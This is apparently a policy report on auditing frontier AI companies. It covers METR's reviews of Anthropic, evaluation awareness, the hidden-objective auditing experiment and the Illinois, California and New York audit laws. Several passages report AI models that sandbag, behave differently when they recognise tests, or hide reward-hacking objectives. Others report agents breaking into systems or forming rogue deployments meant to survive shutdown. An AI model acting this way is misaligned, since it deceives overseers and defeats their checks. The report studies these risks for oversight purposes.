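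An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by sending the auditor's questions to a safer model than the one its customers use. Brundage and colleagues propose several defences. Auditors could test models in an environment that the company cannot observe, and compare the statistical "fingerprint" of the audited model with that of the model on sale. They could also test through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company could not tell which accounts belonged to auditors.

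A model might also behave differently during a test, without anyone at the company intending it, if it recognises that it is being tested. This ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. The danger is that a model may respond to recognising a test by acting more carefully or by deliberately performing badly to seem less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging.

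Krywko describes a related effect, which the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026. Its researchers kept the tasks the same but changed who appeared to be asking. The average effects were small, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when the person seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, so an auditor who reads only the written reasoning could miss the effect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field does not really know how to solve this.

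Chiodo's solution resembles the road test, because he wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen. Some behaviour is also too dangerous to test this way. The West Virginia researchers could safely drive a car on a public road, but an auditor cannot give a model a real chance to attack a power station. Realistic tests have another hazard, which Anthropic discovered in 2026 when its models attacked real companies while writing that they were in a simulation.

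White-box access also lets auditors examine and change a model's internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. An auditor limited to questions and answers could not have tried this. But the technique depends on identifying the right patterns, and researchers cannot yet be sure of finding them all. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months away from being able to plan in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Those few months have passed, so auditors now have more reason to prepare for this.

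### A blind test of auditing with different access

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by giving a model a bad objective and asking teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was exploiting them. The model later exploited other flaws that it had only read about. It had therefore learned a general aim of getting high scores, even when the result was worse for the user.

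Four teams had three days to investigate. The three that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which had no training data and could only query the model through an interface, failed to find it. The successful teams used a mixture of questioning, searches of the training data, and tools that translate parts of a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

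This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but four teams are a very small sample. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would have had a one-in-four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The experiment also cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, because the successful teams had both. In AVERI's terms, it is evidence for white-box and outside-the-box access combined. Searching the data may also have been unusually productive, because the researchers had planted documents that described the flaws. If a harmful tendency arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

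Black-box methods can sometimes work too. In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the model's objective got the model to reveal it by having it write the user's side of the conversation instead of its own. Many commercial interfaces don't allow this, so even slightly more access than usual could help.

The experiment also shows that planted flaws can be used to test auditors, because the researchers could see who found them. An accreditation body could require audit firms to pass such tests before they examine a real developer.

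### Keeping the findings up to date

A developer may change its model several times between annual audits, so Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A major training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as the settings of the public service.

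Each finding would state the conditions it depends on, including the version of the model and its safeguards, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if those conditions changed. A hospital group could then see that an audit from March no longer applied to the product it was using in June. Deciding which changes matter is difficult. If every small update cancels a finding, companies will face constant re-audits or put off useful security fixes. But a series of small changes could make a model dangerous without triggering a review if only large ones count. There is no agreed threshold, and for now auditors would often have to rely on the company to tell them what had changed.

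### Too few auditors and immature tests

According to Brundage and colleagues, specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety tests in January 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody else can check that role's work. By that standard, very few organisations could on their own audit a frontier developer. Kahn reports that Brundage proposes assembling "dream teams" from accounting firms, computer security companies, non-profits and universities. Such teams would increase the supply of auditors, but developers can pay the same experts far more.

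Fear of lawsuits could reduce the supply of auditors further. A company whose share price fell after a bad report might sue the auditor, who has much less money. The paper suggests legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warns that lawmakers must ensure either the developer or the auditor remains liable for harm.

The limits of testing are a bigger obstacle. If auditors get a model to write a working cyberattack, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be unable to or they may have asked in the wrong way. An audit can therefore prove danger more easily than safety, and giving auditors more access reduces this problem without eliminating it. The field also lacks good data on whether two teams with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion, and the paper recommends measuring this and publishing the results.

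Some developers prefer a more selective approach. In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", mainly to confirm or supplement a company's own. Because experts are scarce, it makes some sense to concentrate them on the most serious risks. But if the company decides what is appropriate, outsiders may never examine the areas it has overlooked.

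### Who should set the standards

A badly designed audit system can leave the public less informed than AVERI's plan assumes. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns that such a system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to have an auditor check AI hiring tools for bias but may have been too narrow to change much.

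New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from just 18, but could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not apply to them. In late 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies.

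AVERI answers the group's first warning fairly well, since its auditors would examine the whole company and could widen their inquiry when they found something unexpected. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), an earlier report from the group, also explains why assessors need a scope that the company does not restrict. AVERI's answer to the second warning is weaker, because the paper covers emotional dependence and self-harm but counts biased output only if it is serious enough to risk large-scale harm. Unfair rejections by a hiring tool may need a different kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues agree with the third warning, that giving a company broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit would make matters worse.

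New York also shows why auditors need oversight. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that publishing more auditing standards could do harm, because companies would face a growing number of inconsistent rules that soon went out of date. It proposes a permanent board to develop and keep revising the standards, as similar bodies do in accounting and aviation.

AVERI proposes a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. It would set standards, repeat some audits to check the results, and fine or disqualify bad auditors. A government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could pay salaries high enough to attract experts. To make capture less likely, its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint them.

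The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, also from September 2026, goes further by combining accreditation with funding. It says that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they choose, which fairly describes most private assessments but overlooks the work of AISI and CAISI. A body that accredited and paid auditors could remove companies' power to reward leniency, which inspections alone would not do. It would also hold a great deal of power itself, since an auditor that fell out with it could lose both its licence and its income.

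## METR's reviews of AI companies, 2025 to 2026

No clearinghouse of that kind exists, so an outside body can usually review a frontier developer only if the developer agrees. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, has published several such reviews since 2025, most of them about Anthropic. It split off from another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need.

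### Who pays METR

METR relies on grants and donations and takes no cash from AI companies for its services, so it doesn't receive the kind of fee that gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to be lenient. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is still not independent. According to Gyges, METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth millions of dollars. It also recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also co-wrote the first Anthropic report that METR reviewed.

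METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that about 35 people cannot keep track of a company that employs thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

Gyges has no evidence that these ties changed a finding, and suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the RAND money for METR but admits having no proof. But financial auditors have to avoid such ties even when the ties do no harm, because readers can't tell whether they influenced the audit. Like AISI, METR could also lose access to the companies if its reviews are harsh.

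### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report on sabotage by its own models as practice for duties it might later take on under its frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own against its developer's wishes and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model doing deliberately poor safety research or distorting government decisions. They concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible, because the models were unreliable on long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

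METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how METR and Anthropic worked together. Anthropic sent a draft of its report on 20 August, and the report and the review both came out on 28 October. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview when it finished the review. Anthropic decided what to redact from its own report. Under a non-disclosure agreement, it could also review METR's text before publication, and METR said Anthropic made no changes.

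The list of assumptions led to the most useful discovery. Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may stop writing down its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR, which had no authority over Anthropic, uncovered the mistake just by asking a precise question and following up.

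Anthropic dealt with many of METR's other objections. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic was too confident about some of the evidence. The model might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, which would make its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. METR also gave little weight to the experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams of auditors found a planted objective. METR argued that the objective was so broad and easy to trigger that finding it showed little about whether auditors would catch a rare or subtle one.

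The redactions were small and mostly concerned training methods. METR thought they struck a reasonable balance between the public's interest and Anthropic's wish to keep secrets from competitors. The redacted information supported Anthropic, and METR relied on it to agree that the conclusion also held for Opus 4.1. The public had to take METR's word for that. METR had to trust Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models because it could not verify them directly.

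### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing incident

For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again saw Anthropic's internal critique and received answers to its questions. The version it read included five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published separate reviews of the versions of 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR recommended the February review, which assessed the report as first received, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. Publishing both reviews was an improvement on 2025, when METR described its earlier objections but published only a review of the final draft.

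METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) said that several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour had missed some minor cases, which suggested that there might be others. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

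A reviewer working before a model's release would not have had that last piece of evidence, and it was also weaker than it looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company had not yet noticed the break-in when METR wrote. It happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it shows that an absence of known incidents proves little when nobody has searched for them properly. In its 2025 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic do more to document incidents and share them with reviewers.

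In May 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk by automating research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR kept that judgement in an updated review after Anthropic planned changes to its report.

### Four companies in one report

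METR also wanted to examine AI agents that companies use internally, which the public never sees. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored these models and how fast the models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the companies what it could disclose, and then wrote a public report about all four.

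METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026, agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

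The warning soon looked reasonable, because models at OpenAI, one of the four participants, broke into Hugging Face in July. METR reported making minor edits to its text after the companies commented, but its summary mentions no changes to the companies' practices.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they did approve the release of their own information. METR disclosed the concessions it made to get them to take part. Any company could leave silently before approving the release of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise what they had supplied, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

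Companies could leave without the public knowing, which makes the sample hard to interpret. If six companies joined and two left after receiving damning private reports, the public would see a report on the four better companies and have no reason to suspect that the other two had taken part. Nothing suggests this happened, and the four that stayed accepted a fairly worrying conclusion. Still, the report covers only companies that chose to be in it, and xAI, for example, was not among them.

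Because the report did not compare the companies, it also had less effect on the market. A hospital group choosing a supplier could learn that the industry had a problem, but not which of the four companies handled it best. A careful company therefore gained little advantage over a careless one, like an honest seller in Akerlof's used-car market.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

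Anthropic published its second full Risk Report in August 2026. It covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, according to a cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment.

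On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small changes, mainly to wording and part of their method, but did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's account had been public for more than two months when the review came out.

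METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A company and a reviewer who agree about today's model for different reasons may disagree sharply about the next one. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model capable of causing it, a model inclined to cause it, and safeguards that fail. The company puts these chances at 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The reviewer accepts the 1 per cent, but thinks the evidence on the other two is too weak to justify anything below 50 per cent each. If the three are independent, the chances multiply as follows (all the figures are invented):

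| Chance that the model is capable | Company's estimate of the risk | Reviewer's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (today's model) | 0.005 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| 50 per cent (a later model) | 0.25 per cent | 12.5 per cent |

Both might call today's risk low. Once the model becomes more capable, the company could still say so and the reviewer could not.

Models' capabilities have been rising quickly. In 2025, Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. By June 2026, METR (2026) told its supporters that agents could recreate complex computer programs that would take people weeks. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of task, but a safety argument that relies on models' limited capabilities will not stay valid for long.

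METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This matters because a verdict of "low" is weaker evidence if the method would often give it even when the risk is high. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high. If the method would produce a verdict of "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 60 per cent of the time when it is high, that verdict should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 14 per cent. If the method nearly always missed high risks, the verdict should barely change the estimate.

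Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In 2025, by contrast, the withheld material had helped Anthropic's case. Outsiders could not have discovered this weakness from the public report, and they still cannot check whether METR interpreted the examples fairly. If Anthropic had used its veto, they would not have known to ask about the examples.

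Anthropic could fairly reply that it had called the risk low and had not claimed to rule out misalignment. Its report also listed limitations, including the possibility that its models recognised tests more often than it believed. METR's verdict was an expert opinion, since there is no agreed standard for judging such a report. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She argues that standards will not develop if everyone has to rely on judgements whose basis is secret.

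Cotra's objection applies more to judgements about future danger than to statements of fact. Without any theory of misalignment, METR could establish in 2025 that Anthropic's account of its training was wrong, but not that the chance of catastrophe was low.

The review also somewhat weakens Gyges's case, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call its argument far from adequate. But in each of its reviews of misalignment, METR has agreed with the company that the risk was low. The published reviews don't show whether the risk really was low or whether METR found it easier to criticise the reasoning than the conclusion because it values its access.

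METR's verdict did not require Anthropic to change anything. Five days before the verdict, the company had announced a large increase in METR's access, but that followed Amodei's promise in September and was not a response to the review.

### More access and more redactions

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR staff "employee-like access". The team of six had company computers, office space, and access to nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

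The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but the drawback of this approach was that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

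In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Unlike the likelihood of a catastrophe, this threshold is something Anthropic defined itself, so Anthropic and METR could in principle use evidence to settle whether the models had crossed it. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and its August report listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes.

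Anthropic redacted nothing from October's lightweight review but most of the key evidence from November's much deeper assessment. The difference is partly due to subject matter, since details of how AI speeds up research are valuable to rivals. But a reviewer with more access is also likely to learn more that the company wants to keep secret, which leaves the public to take more on trust. A second evaluator with the same access could help justify that trust by reporting whether it reached the same conclusions.

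### How the reviews compare with the assurance levels

Apart from the 2025 review, which Brundage and colleagues counted as AAL-1, nobody has graded these reviews, but the access that METR had gives a rough idea of where they belong:

| Review | What METR relied on | What METR concluded | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, company's answers, one interview | Risk very low; some evidence overstated | AAL-1 |
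| March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, company's answers, some of METR's own test results | Risk very low; several supporting claims weak | AAL-1 |
| May 2026 | Internal models with their reasoning, private information from four companies | Small rogue deployments plausible, but not robust ones | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| October 2026 | One unredacted report | Risk probably low; argument far from adequate | Below AAL-1 |

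METR thus made its harshest criticism of Anthropic's misalignment argument in the review where it had the least access. It could see gaps in the argument without testing a model. With deeper access, METR might have filled some of those gaps or found worse problems, but a reviewer who reads only the company's own report cannot tell which.

The new arrangement at Anthropic could support an AAL-2 audit, since METR's team can examine the company's practices from inside. An AAL-3 audit would need wider access, under terms that bind the company even when it objects. METR cannot demand documents, fine a company or delay a release, and no law required any of the four companies to take part in the May exercise. METR tentatively planned to repeat that exercise in late 2026, if the companies agreed.

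## Illinois requires yearly audits of AI companies

METR could review the four companies only because they agreed to it. An Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, and says the law is otherwise very similar to earlier ones in California and New York.

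### What California and New York left out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this report summarises the company's risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

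Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't assign anyone to check regularly whether a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law because enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

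The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire auditors and send a report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers removed the audit requirement in an amendment, along with a section protecting whistleblowers. The office of Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, thought existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did, but no existing law did the same for the audit requirement.

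In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it with California's text. The compromise that followed weakened the bill further, cutting the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size and dropping a ban on releasing any model that its own developer judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
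| In force | January 2026 | 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

All three laws draw on an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Experts convened by Newsom wrote the report. Under this approach, the state lets companies design their own safety practices because they know the most about their models. In return, the companies disclose enough for others to check. The experts also recommended third-party audits, which California left out of SB 53.

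*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, examines how California is carrying out SB 53. It starts from an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws.

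The usefulness of that evidence will depend on choices California makes now, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports need attention first. Detail matters for auditing because an examiner can compare a framework with what the company did only if the framework names the tests, the scores that count as dangerous and the safeguards the company must then apply.

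Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California must get better at evaluating AI and make sure it learns of serious incidents. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which introduces a bill to strengthen SB 53, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state.

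The Carnegie report also shows how small this field is. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the lighter approach in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a good reason to keep technical requirements out of a statute, but it is a weaker objection to audits like those Illinois chose, which hold companies to plans they wrote themselves and can revise.

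### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Act counts only three kinds of incident: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so voters will learn nothing from these audits about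 how the Pentagon uses AI.

A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the start date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The auditor does not need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the findings.

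That last rule stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire someone else next year, which is how factories in Gujarat rewarded lenient auditors. In the auditor's inequality, V is therefore still the value of the client's future business. The Act does not require companies to change auditors regularly, and it does not expressly prevent an audit firm from selling the same client other services. The ban on financial interests covers only the auditor and its client. The report must disclose conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff, but the Act has no provision on donors like those whose links to Anthropic worry METR's critic Gyges.

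The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company had to publish. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and removing documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who keeps few notes leaves little for a second examiner to check. The Act does not explicitly mention staff interviews or direct access to models, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue that it counts as necessary material.

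The report must contain:

- a statement of whether the company has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and recommendations for fixing them
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature

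Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first report may not be public until well into 2028 or later.

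The Act limits the audit to section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in section 15, so an auditor could report full compliance with section 10 without checking whether the company reported incidents on time. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the company's obligations under the Act.

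### How a company with a weak framework can pass

The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance audit, which checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law. An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework, if followed, would reduce the risk enough. A compliance audit can therefore reach different results for two equally dangerous models. Suppose two developers each have a model that answers 60 per cent of a set of expert virology questions correctly. One developer's framework requires extra safeguards above 50 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent, and both release their models without the extra safeguards. The first developer has broken its framework, so the auditor must report a deviation and the attorney general can seek a fine. The second gets a clean report.

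The Act penalises companies for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that sees its model approaching the 50 per cent threshold can raise the threshold to 70 per cent. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the model could already be on sale by then. Publication exposes the company to criticism, since researchers could see that it had loosened the threshold. However, they would usually lack the private test results that would help them judge whether 70 per cent was safe.

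One clause of the Act covers more than the company's own promises. Section 10 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announced that its model could not help an amateur make a virus, an auditor would have grounds to compare the announcement with the company's test results. A company could avoid much of this scrutiny by making only vague statements.

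Compliance audits also have the advantage that auditors can do them now. They can check as a matter of fact whether a company ran the tests it promised, whereas deciding whether its safeguards are adequate takes the kind of judgement that Cotra thinks the field can't yet standardise. None of the three state laws defines how much risk is acceptable, and New York dropped the clause that came closest to doing so, so an Illinois auditor would have no legal standard for failing a company over a weak framework.

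In the OpenAI case, if the company's framework had promised to monitor models' reasoning in all risky tests, an auditor could have reported that the company left out the hacking tests. Without that promise, the company would have complied with its framework. The review of internal controls might have been more useful, since it could have revealed that warnings were not reaching the right leaders.

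California may try to close this gap. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider having frameworks independently verified against standards that the verifier considers adequate. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the resulting recommendations are that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. If the state did so, an auditor could fail a company whose plan fell below the baseline.

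### What the state can see

No Illinois official has an explicit right to read the full audit report. The attorney general and the emergency agency receive a redacted copy, and any access they request under the Act is also "with redactions". The company decides what to remove, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Nobody else has to confirm that the redactions are fair, and the company also writes the summary that most people will read.

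The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests. Lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps because a company handed one over or a court ordered it to. The duty to keep the full version would help in a lawsuit, but the attorney general would first need a reason to sue, and the strongest reason might be in the redacted text. New York's original bill had let its attorney general read the unredacted safety plan.

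This arrangement weakens the audit more than the same redactions would weaken one of METR's reviews. METR's readers had to trust METR because nobody with legal power was involved. Illinois has an official with legal power but doesn't guarantee that the official sees the evidence.

### Whether the penalties deter

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. For a large frontier developer, the maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Violations include skipping the audit, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, and the share is smaller for companies with higher revenue.

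Under the deterrence condition, p × F ≥ g, these fines can deter little. Suppose a yearly audit raises the chance of exposing a lapse from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. At the higher penalty of $3 million, the expected fine rises from $30,000 to $1.5 million, which is far too little to deter a company from skipping a safeguard that costs $200 million. Even if discovery were certain, the penalty would deter only lapses worth $3 million or less to the company. New York's original maximum of $30 million would also have been too low to deter skipping the $200 million safeguard.

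The state could seek a larger total penalty by counting several violations, such as one for each model released in breach of the framework. If a lapse is worth $200 million to a company and has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to be $1 billion to deter it. The state would have to prove 334 separate violations and win the maximum for each to reach that total.

The penalty is small even compared with the cost of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that hired no auditor might save as much in the first year as it paid in fines. Fines for repeat offences would usually exceed the cost of a modest audit. A company trying to save money is therefore more likely to buy the cheapest audit that meets the Act's terms.

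Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from publication. If R is the business a company loses when a bad finding becomes public, the condition becomes p × (F + R) ≥ g. With a 50 per cent chance of exposure, a $3 million fine and a lapse that saves $200 million, R has to be at least $397 million. A large developer could plausibly lose that much if banks and hospital groups stopped buying from it. Such a loss is much less plausible if the public can read only that the auditor found a deviation in a redacted procedure.

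The Act leaves people's rights under other laws intact, so victims of an accident might also cite a published finding in which the auditor had warned the company about the fault that harmed them. The prospect of a large court award could persuade directors to act on a finding that carried only a small fine. This works best when the auditor has identified the fault that later causes harm, which a compliance audit may not have covered.

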